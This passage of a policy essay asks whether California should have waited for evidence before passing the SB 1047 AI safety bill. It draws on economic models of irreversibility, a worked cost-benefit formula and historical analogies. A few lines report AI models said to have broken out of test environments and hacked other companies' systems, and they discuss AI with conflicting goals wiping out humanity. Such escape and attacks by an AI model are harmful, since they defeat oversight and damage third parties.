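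But a governor could accept all of this as evidence and still find it too weak. Bommasani and colleagues still called the evidence on the uncertain risks "inconclusive" in June 2025, after several months of more worrying results. They concluded that California should look for policies that would produce better evidence.

That reasoning supports some of the bill's duties more than others. Its published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections closely resemble measures that the group recommends even though the evidence is inconclusive. The group's eight principles include nothing like the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". Weak evidence also matters most for this ban, because the ban could have kept a useful product off the market.

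The group's report gives less support to the bill's thresholds. It advises against relying on training compute or other measures of cost alone, and suggests that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers who deserve closer attention. SB 1047 relied on only two such measures, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have escaped the law altogether, whatever tests might have shown. A defender could still argue that the bill used the measures partly as a filter, since developers above the thresholds then had to test what their models could do.

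The definition therefore seems to rebut the charge that most of the bill's process duties lacked evidence, but it offers little support for the release ban or the thresholds. It also doesn't help with Newsom's demand for a solution informed by a trajectory analysis, which SB 1047 failed to meet because nobody had done the analysis. Taken literally, that demand would also exclude any later law whose only scientific basis was the California Report.

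### What happened to the infrastructure assessments?

Newsom had also promised evidence from the state's security agencies, whose risk analyses he praised in the veto message. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) gave two centers within Cal OES until March 2024 to finish the first analysis, on energy. It also required them to give the governor a classified briefing and, where appropriate, make public recommendations on testing AI systems and keeping them under human control.

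Six months after that deadline, Newsom signed SB 896, which put the work into law. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 896 Signing Message* that Cal OES had been analyzing energy risks with frontier model companies and had brought power providers together to share information about threats and security strategies. He reported no findings and didn't say whether the energy analysis was complete. His office said Cal OES would assess water systems in the coming year.

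An earlier version of SB 896 might have given legislators the full analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896* (2024), a study of the bill as it stood in July 2024, describes a duty to update the energy analysis periodically and provide it to both the governor and the legislature. But under the final law, section 11549.65 of the California Government Code, Cal OES performs a risk analysis "as appropriate" and gives it to the governor. The legislature receives only "a high-level summary" each year, and Cal OES does not have to publish anything.

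Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how to black out California would be very useful to an attacker. But legislators can't base a law on an analysis they haven't read, and outsiders can't check whether the governor has drawn the right conclusions from it.

Few results have become public. As of late August 2026, Cal OES's web page *Reports to the Legislature* listed nine reports for 2025, on subjects such as earthquake warnings and school cybersecurity. It listed no reports for 2026 and no summary of AI risks to infrastructure. Cal OES may have sent a summary without listing it.

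Legislative staff also seem to have had little from Cal OES to draw on. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 833, a bill to require human oversight of AI systems that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. Findings from Cal OES would have been directly relevant, but the committee's *SB 833* (2025) describes only the agency's duty to analyze these threats and gives no results. The committee's staff drew on the international review and other public sources to describe the risks, and they cited the expert group's draft on how to define a frontier model.

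On 10 August 2026 Newsom announced a program to defend the state's infrastructure against cyberattacks that use AI. To justify the program, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (California Governor's Office, 2026) cites AI developers' disclosures that their systems could carry out sophisticated cyber operations independently in controlled tests, and a federal warning about a suspected Iranian operation against more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. Its list of the state's earlier steps on AI and cybersecurity includes SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, but not SB 896 or any assessment of California's own water systems.

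## Does waiting for evidence mean acting too late?

Supporters of SB 1047 responded to calls for better evidence by arguing that a state that waits for it will act too late. Their argument has four premises.

- Some of the harms are irreversible. Nobody can revive the victims of an attack, or recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
- AI capabilities grow quickly, so the first dangerous model may follow soon after the last harmless one.
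- Laws take time to pass and more time to take effect.
- For a catastrophe, the only conclusive evidence may be the catastrophe itself.

If all four are true, a state that waits for conclusive evidence will probably have no rule in force when the harm occurs. Transformer illustrated the point about evidence by comparing an AI disaster to a nuclear winter, which nobody wants to learn about from experience.

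But the conclusion holds only for *conclusive* evidence. Test results, near misses and small attacks might come well before a catastrophe, and a government could act on those. The argument also assumes that the law would work.

A federal bill from late 2026 gives an idea of how long laws take. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for frontier models, in a press release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which they consider its biggest problem. However, the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

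The time horizons that METR measures would grow about 6-fold in 18 months if they doubled every seven months, or 64-fold if they doubled every three months, as they roughly did after the veto. The 18 months don't include the time Congress would need to pass the bill.

### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

The January 2025 edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society vulnerable.

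Waiting to see whether AI is dangerous protects a legislature from passing an unnecessary rule, meaning one aimed at a danger that was never real. The legislature could still pass an ineffective rule, which doesn't reduce a danger that is real.

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This adds to the evidence dilemma the point that a government can lose its power to fix a problem even if no catastrophe ever happens.

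The economist Joshua Gans describes the same problem, without naming Collingridge, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He points to nuclear power, where military needs rather than safety or efficiency guided the early choices of technology, and the industry then kept to those choices. He worries that AI developers will similarly concentrate on a few designs, so that a regulator who discovers a harm will have no good alternative to steer them toward. He suggests funding research on neglected designs while one design dominates the market.

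Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct later. Economists had reached a similar idea a few years earlier.

### What is the option to wait worth?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A government that waits can still develop the land later, but it can't get the wilderness back once it builds. So if it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, it has an extra reason to wait. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open "quasi-option value".

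In an example with invented numbers, a dam would bring in 10 this decade and 10 the next, for a total of 20. The untouched valley is worth nothing this decade and, with equal chances, either 36 or nothing the next, so its average value is 18. A government that compares 20 with 18 will build the dam. But if it waits ten years and learns what the valley is worth, it has an even chance of keeping a valley worth 36 or building the dam and getting 10. Waiting is worth 23 on average, which is more than building now, even though the government gives up a decade of income from the dam.

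Applied to AI, this reasoning can favor regulating early or waiting, depending on which step is harder to undo. Publishing a powerful model's weights is hard to undo, like building the dam, while delaying publication keeps both options open. But the OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, may also be irreversible, for example when money goes into equipment with only one use. If a law made AI companies build costly compliance systems or leave California for good, repealing it would not bring back the money or the companies. A legislator who fears this can use Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to argue for waiting.

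Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports caution only if information arrives over time whether or not anyone takes the risky step. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that they assumed it does.

### Does better science ahead justify more caution now?

The precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether ordinary economics supports this principle. They modeled people who enjoy consuming something now that may cause damage later, and who will know more about the damage before they choose again.

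The prospect of learning more may lead these people to hold back now so that they can still respond to bad news. But it may also make them worry less, because they expect to handle the problem better once they understand it. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science leads to earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

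A standard way to describe attitudes to risk uses a single number, γ, which is higher for people who dislike risk more. At a consumption level *x*, risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition is then

γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

Economists often assume that γ is above 1, in which case expecting better science is a reason to do less now. This holds only if there is no hard limit on what can be undone later. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility can justify precaution, but conclude that the economic basis for it is weak because of other effects like this one.

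So economics doesn't support a general rule that governments should act early under uncertainty, or that they should do nothing until the science is settled.

### A model of adopting AI while learning about it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the idea of irreversibility to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, it changes at the rate

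dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ describes how soon a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one. In their example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. Two quiet years then lower μ only to 18.4 percent, and 20 quiet years lower it to 8.4 percent.

With learning this slow, the best policy is gradual adoption. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years.

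If the new technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. They discount the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its first year's value. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent, the multiple is 500. The benefits also grow, but a delay of a few years reduces them only slightly.

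In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a government could do better by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seems safe enough.

The model partly supports the worry about fast growth, but it isn't a case for SB 1047. Its planner controls who uses AI, while the bill mostly regulated how companies develop it. The long delays also depend on harsh assumptions, including that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions, and add that faster adoption may become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. A bill like SB 1047 could therefore be an alternative to slow adoption if it prevented misuse.

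### What if people learn only by using AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Arrow and Fisher, assume that knowledge arrives with time. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use AI widely.

His argument is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say that using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 each year, but there is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful and does damage of 4 each year. In the first year, the expected result is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. Now suppose that a year of use reveals the truth:

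- If people can stop using a harmful system, they have a 70 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second year. The two-year total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so they should start now.
- If they can't stop, the total is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so they should not adopt it so widely.
- If a laboratory could find out the truth in the first year without anyone using the system, they should wait. They would avoid the initial loss and expect 0.7.

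Gans argues that waiting is a mistake where people can reverse course and can learn only from experience. He is thinking of harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which resemble problems from earlier waves of computing. His argument is persuasive for a chatbot that makes students lazy, because a school can notice and change its policy.

The argument for waiting is much less persuasive for the mass-casualty attacks that SB 1047 addressed. Society could stop using a model after an attack, but it could not undo the deaths. Nearly all the useful lessons about such attacks therefore have to come from tests, near misses and smaller incidents.

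### A worked example

The pieces of the argument fit into one formula. Imagine a state that can adopt a rule now or wait until it knows whether a danger is real. The numbers below are invented, and the letters stand for:

- *p*, the probability that the danger is real;
- *T*, the years until the truth is known;
- *L*, the years a new law then takes to pass and start;
- *R*, the years it takes to repeal a rule that proves unnecessary;
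- *c*, the yearly cost of the rule;
- *hH*, the expected yearly loss if the danger is real, where *h* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe and *H* is its cost;
- *e*, the share of that loss which the rule prevents.

If the danger is real, a state that acts now has *T* + *L* years of protection that it would lack if it waited, and each year is worth *ehH* − *c*. If the danger is not real, the state pays *c* for *T* + *R* years and gets nothing. Acting now is better when

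p(T + L)(ehH − c) > (1 − p)c(T + R)

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *T* is two years, *L* is one year and *R* is three years. Suppose also that the rule costs $0.1 billion a year and the expected loss is $20 billion a year, for example from a 2 percent annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. In billions of dollars, the left side is then 0.3 × (20*e* − 0.1) and the right side is 0.45. Acting now is better if *e* is more than 0.08, which means the rule must prevent more than 8 percent of the expected loss.

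| Change to the example | Share of the loss the rule must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Danger is ten times less likely (*p* = 0.01) | 83% |
| Expected loss is ten times smaller ($2 billion) | 80% |
| Rule costs ten times as much ($1 billion) | 80% |
| New law takes 18 months (*L* = 1.5) | 6.9% |
| Repeal takes ten years (*R* = 10) | 18.5% |
| Rule ends as soon as the danger proves unreal (*R* = 0) | 3.5% |

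A law that takes 18 months to start, like most of the SAFE AI Act draft, only slightly strengthens the case for acting early. If *L* and *R* are equal, the delays cancel and the formula becomes *pehH* > *c*, an ordinary comparison of benefits and costs. The small gain from a longer *L* also assumes that a rule adopted today starts today. If the early rule also needs 18 months to start, the state gets only two extra years of protection, and the required share rises from 6.9 to 8.4 percent.

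Rapid progress in AI can matter more. If the expected loss starts at $20 billion but doubles each year, it totals $140 billion over the three years instead of $60 billion. The rule then has to prevent only 3.4 percent of the loss. More than half of the loss falls in the last year, when the state knows the truth but its new law is not yet in force.

The answer also depends on how much of the loss the rule prevents. With the original numbers, adopting the rule now gains $0.72 billion on average if it prevents 20 percent of the loss, but loses $0.36 billion on average if it prevents 2 percent. Even if the danger were certain, a rule that prevented less than half a percent of the loss would not be worth its cost.

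A weakness in the usual argument that waiting for evidence means acting too late is that nobody in 2024 knew how much SB 1047's protocols and audits would add to what companies said they were already doing. Without knowing that, nobody could tell whether the bill would meet even a modest requirement like 8 percent.

### Dean Ball on how much warning there would be

While SB 1047 was still pending, the policy analyst Dean Ball responded to the argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the bill premature. He argued that if models became dangerous, lawmakers could use the evidence to write a better law, and that the evidence would probably push the federal government to act, which he preferred to action by California.

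Ball thinks that anyone who fears acting too late has to believe that models will leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, that the dangerous models will be uncontrolled, and that policymakers will stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months this takes.

He finds the leap the most believable, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He doubts that dangerous models would be uncontrolled. Companies that keep their weights private can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible, and he didn't expect a company like Meta to knowingly publish the weights of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

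Ball is most confident that governments would react. He points out that the federal government took sweeping control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic, and that the Defense Production Act could let the government seize an AI company's computers and intellectual property.

These are good reasons to doubt that a few years without SB 1047 would be fatal. But the too-late argument assumes less than Ball claims. Policymakers could act too late even if models improve gradually, because the change may go unnoticed, and a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Even policymakers who care about the risk could act too late if they move more slowly than the technology.

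His pandemic example partly weakens his argument. Governments did move fast, but only after the virus was spreading, and their measures were among the most expensive and disruptive in living memory. A government that relies on emergency powers is likely to act late and bluntly, which is a reason to prefer milder rules earlier, if they work.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Members of both parties sponsored the SAFE AI Act draft, and Jacobs justified it by saying that models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Another federal bill would require approval before a model's release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect make the Trump administration's existing practice official. So the government did respond, as Ball predicted, and it began without a new law. But in early December Congress was still considering drafts, and most of the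 strongest draft's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised a different objection in the summer of 2024. They argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. People who forecast extinction from AI have no record of similar events and no good theory, so their numbers are mostly personal judgment.

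In the worked example, the rule has to prevent 8 percent of the loss if the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, but 83 percent if the chance is 1 percent. No method available in 2024 could reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent one, so reasonable people could put their own guess into the formula and get the answer they already favored.

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied two weeks before the veto in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), an essay for the legal site Lawfare. He points out that governments already act on dangers they can't quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. He quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and answers that the principle would invalidate a great many existing laws.

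Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk by breaking it into three steps: how likely AI is to surpass human abilities, how likely such an AI is to have goals that conflict with ours, and how likely it is to then wipe us out. Each step has some relevant history, such as computers that beat people at chess, AI systems that misbehaved, and species that died out when people or invasive animals arrived. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the overall risk.

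The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If each probability could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the product could be from 0.8 to 51 percent, which is too wide a range to be much use in the formula.

Tokson's better argument does not rely on probabilities. When a new technology has a real chance of causing a catastrophe and nobody can say how large the chance is, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. The worst case without a rule is a catastrophe, and a rule would make it somewhat less likely or less severe, while adding the rule's own burdens. By this standard, even a rule that helps only a little is worth having.

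A well-known problem with maximin is that almost any new technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe. Tokson therefore limits the rule to "nontrivial" risks. But deciding whether a risk is trivial requires at least a rough idea of its probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has. For an estimate, Tokson cites a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. The survey is evidence that people who know the technology are seriously worried, but these experts have no record of successful predictions about extinction.

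Both sides were also arguing about human extinction, a larger danger than the $500 million cyberattack on critical infrastructure that SB 1047 covered. Analysts have far more evidence for estimating the risk of cyberattacks than the risk of extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker against SB 1047 than against a law meant only to prevent extinction. Tokson called the bill "a small step in the right direction", and he accepts that lawmakers may reject a rule if they think the benefits of the AI it holds back are greater than the harms.

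### Rules that are hard to repeal

Critics of early regulation worry that a bad law will outlast the reason for it. In the worked example, the delay in repealing a rule matters more than any other delay. If repeal takes ten years instead of three, the share of the loss that the rule must prevent rises from 8 to 18.5 percent. There are good reasons to expect slow repeal. Auditors and consultants earn money from the rule, large companies that have already paid to comply may like the burden it places on smaller competitors, and politicians don't want to have repealed a safety law just before an accident.

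Ball raises a concern that the formula leaves out. He expects many promising technologies in the coming decade and fears that SB 1047 would set a precedent for regulating them on speculation. People can also exploit uncertainty to argue for or against acting. The economists Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties may take advantage of missing evidence, and that others may misuse precaution for demagogy or protectionism.

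A legislature can make a law easier to undo by giving it an expiry date, so that it ends unless lawmakers renew it. If the rule in the example ended as soon as the danger proved unreal, it would have to prevent only 3.5 percent of the loss. An expiry date doesn't recover money that companies have already spent, and lawmakers may renew a law out of habit, but it addresses much of the worry that a law will be permanent.

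Legislators could also pass a law early but have its restrictions begin only when a particular danger appears. Transformer favors such "if-then commitments", which policy researchers such as Holden Karnofsky developed. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to protect the model's weights from theft and keep determined attackers from getting that advice. Until then, the developer would only have to make a plan and keep testing.

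Transformer argues for setting this up in advance because a new law might take another 24 months after a model crosses the line. With a trigger already in law, *L* is close to zero. Waiting is then safer, so in the worked example a full rule would have to prevent almost 12 percent of the loss, up from 8 percent, to be worth adopting immediately.

The trigger is the weak point, because someone has to choose the dangerous ability and a test for it, and a dangerous model could pass a poor test without setting off the restrictions. Transformer argued in 2024 that researchers didn't yet know enough to write specific triggers into law, and that it was better to require companies to adopt and follow their own, which is roughly what SB 1047 did.

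### Does the argument apply to Newsom?

The argument that conclusive evidence may be the catastrophe itself does not rebut Newsom's position. He also refused to wait for a catastrophe, and he asked for a trajectory analysis, which researchers can do before anyone is hurt. The argument is a better answer to the trade groups that had called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical".

The point about slow laws does apply to Newsom, because his veto left California waiting for a study, a new bill and then the new law to take effect. If the study takes nine months and the law takes effect 18 months after it passes, the state will go without a rule for more than two years, even if the legislature passes the law the day after it reads the study. Nothing in Newsom's message suggests that he had weighed the harm this delay could do.

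Newsom could reply that he was waiting for a better law as well as better evidence, which can be a good reason to wait. If SB 1047 would have prevented 2 percent of the expected loss and a law informed by research would prevent 20 percent, the second law would be far more valuable, even if it came later.

But California could have enacted SB 1047 and improved it when the research came in. Newsom's reply works only if SB 1047 would have made a better law less likely, or would have done too much harm in the meantime. He hinted at the first when he wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since voters who think a problem is solved may not press for more. But a first law might also create the officials, records and expertise that make a second one easier to write. Newsom offered no evidence on which of these effects was more likely.

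## What happened when earlier regulators waited, or did not?

People who want early rules for AI cite tobacco and climate change, while those who fear hasty rules cite health scares that proved unfounded and good drugs that reached patients late. Either side can win the argument by choosing its examples, so it helps to ask the same questions about each case: what people knew and when, who held the evidence, when rules came, and what harm the delay or haste caused.

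| Case | An early warning | Who held the evidence | First broad rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950, studies of lung cancer | Independent researchers, later also the companies | Warning on cigarette packs, 1966 | 16 |
| Climate change | 1968, report for the oil industry | Oil companies, universities, governments | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 29 |
| Internet security | 1976, article on computer crime | Academic and government researchers | US law against computer fraud, 1986 | 10 |
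| Ozone layer | 1974, theory of ozone loss | Academic scientists | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, worries among biologists | The biologists doing the work | Voluntary pause, 1974 | 1 |

### Tobacco and oil

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link to lung cancer in 1964, and from 1966 companies had to print one line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues recount that the industry lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states.

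Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm from smoking, even though their own research had confirmed it. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. Lawsuits eventually made the companies' internal documents public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

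Tobacco is a weaker precedent for SB 1047 than it looks. By 1964 the US government had counts of deaths and the Surgeon General's judgment that smoking was harmful. Legislators who still held back were disregarding strong evidence, and even someone who insisted on "demonstrable" harm could have voted for a tough law. In September 2024 nobody had comparable evidence linking AI to mass casualties. The cases are similar in that AI developers know more about their products than outsiders do, as tobacco companies did.

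The oil industry also knew early about the risk of climate change. In 1968 a Stanford Research Institute report, commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. The report considered a 25 percent increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. Measured from 1968, the actual increase was about 14 percent, so the report correctly predicted a rise but overestimated its size. Exxon's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

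Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have led to better decisions on climate change. It might have helped, but secrecy explains less of the delay here than it does for tobacco. University scientists were making similar projections, and President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers had warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965. Governments had much of the evidence and still did little, largely because cutting emissions was expensive and each country could hope that others would do it. Even so, the delay looks costly. The Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5 percent of economic output a year, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent.

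### The internet and encryption

A 1976 article on computer crime described 339 cases with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganized to secure easily. Twelve years later Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to count the computers on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Morris was convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and they became harder to fix as the internet grew from a government project into a commercial network.

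Bommasani and colleagues see the aftermath of the Morris worm as a missed chance to build security into the internet while it was small. The worm shows that a minor disaster can pass without much reform, which is a reason to doubt that small AI incidents will produce good laws before large ones happen. Their estimate of the cost is less useful. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Losses on that scale presumably include a lot of fraud that no 1980s design could have prevented.

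Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, takes almost the opposite lesson from the same history. He suggests that the early internet might be a best case, in which the government paid for research and left engineers free to experiment. He accepts that different early choices might, for example, have made censorship harder, but he declines to say that stronger government control would have been better. Nobody can test how the internet would have developed if the network of the 1980s had been more secure and perhaps slower to grow.

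His cautionary example is encryption, the scrambling of data so that only authorized people can read it. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because it feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and engineers built deliberately weak, "export-grade" options into technical standards. Some of those options were still present decades after the controls ended. In 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio standard used by public safety organizations around the world.

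The security agencies had a real concern, but their rule made many people less secure. The closest parallel for AI is a restriction on publishing model weights. As with encryption software, anyone can copy the weights once they are published.

### Ozone and recombinant DNA

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later, before anyone had observed serious ozone loss. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

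When negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they had a theory of how CFCs destroy ozone and measurements of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but no settled proof that CFCs had caused the hole. Research flights over Antarctica were collecting the decisive measurements that same month. When the evidence came in, governments tightened the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely. United Nations scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

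Governments acted on CFCs before the science was settled, and it worked. But they had advantages that AI legislators lack. The theory of ozone depletion predicted the type of damage and roughly how it would grow with emissions. A few companies made CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986.

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA had much less evidence. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating bacteria that could give people cancer. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to pause two types of experiment, and laboratories around the world complied. According to *Trust in Science*, one type could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other combined bacterial or viral DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumors.

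About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes their main principle as matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, loosened them substantially from 1979, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The feared bacteria never appeared. The precautions may have worked, but when researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a tumor virus in the late 1970s, the results suggested that the danger had been small to begin with.

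The precautions had drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the Yale scientist Francis Black, who complained at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety measures would use up grant money and delay cancer research, and said "it behooves us to accept some risk." But the pause lasted only about seven months. The guidelines were also conditions on research funding, so officials could relax them without asking Congress to repeal a law. That is the main reason overestimating the danger did so little harm, and it supports making rules that are easy to undo.

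Asilomar is a less encouraging precedent for voluntary restraint. The biologists who agreed to pause were mostly academics who knew each other, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Scientists later called for a pause on editing the genes of human embryos, but a researcher in China went ahead and in 2018 announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Colleagues who knew of his plans had not stopped him.

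### What did slower drug approval cost?

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from this. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he compared the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market with the loss of useful ones that never reached it.

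Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to a paper quoted by Healthcare Economist, Peltzman concluded that the law's net cost to patients was about the same as a 5 to 10 percent tax on every prescription.

The law cannot explain the whole decline, because drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no comparable rule at the time. But new drugs had been arriving at a steady rate until 1962, and the drop was abrupt, so it is hard to believe that the law had no effect. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site reports that policy experts gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception". It is understandable that officials would dislike them, because a patient harmed by a bad drug can be identified and may sue, while someone who dies for lack of a drug that nobody developed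 usually doesn't know it.

In *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Casey Mulligan found that approving vaccines faster in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A regulator can evidently be too slow even when the product is risky and the public is nervous.

This research is a much better objection to licensing AI than to SB 1047, which would not have made developers prove to an agency that a model was useful or safe before selling it. The bill's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" could still have delayed some good products, and nobody in 2024 measured the harm from such delays or the ban's benefit.

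### Does similar rhetoric mean a similar danger?

Casper and colleagues print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess which come from the debate on AI. One is from a cancer doctor who, speaking to Congress about tobacco in 1965, wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science behind a proposed climate change policy was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from Lofgren and her colleagues, who grant in their 2024 letter to Newsom that the risks may justify precaution and add, "But current evidence suggests otherwise."

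The resemblance shows that a call for more evidence can serve people who want no rule at all. A legislator who hears such a call should ask what evidence would be enough and who will collect it, because someone who can't answer may only be stalling.

An opponent's request for more evidence is almost no help in judging whether a danger is real. Suppose opponents of a rule ask for more evidence 95 percent of the time when a danger is real and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. Someone who gave the danger a 10 percent chance should raise that to only 10.5 percent after hearing them ask. The request would be informative only if people rarely made it about false alarms, but they routinely do, because the evidence for a false alarm really is lacking.

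The tobacco companies were condemned because their public statements didn't match their own files. Nothing like that has come to light about Lofgren, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as one camp. But they point out that five of the seventeen researchers who asked for a "high evidentiary standard" had ties to companies that the researchers' article didn't disclose. The five included Li, one of the leaders of Newsom's expert group. A later note on the article mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

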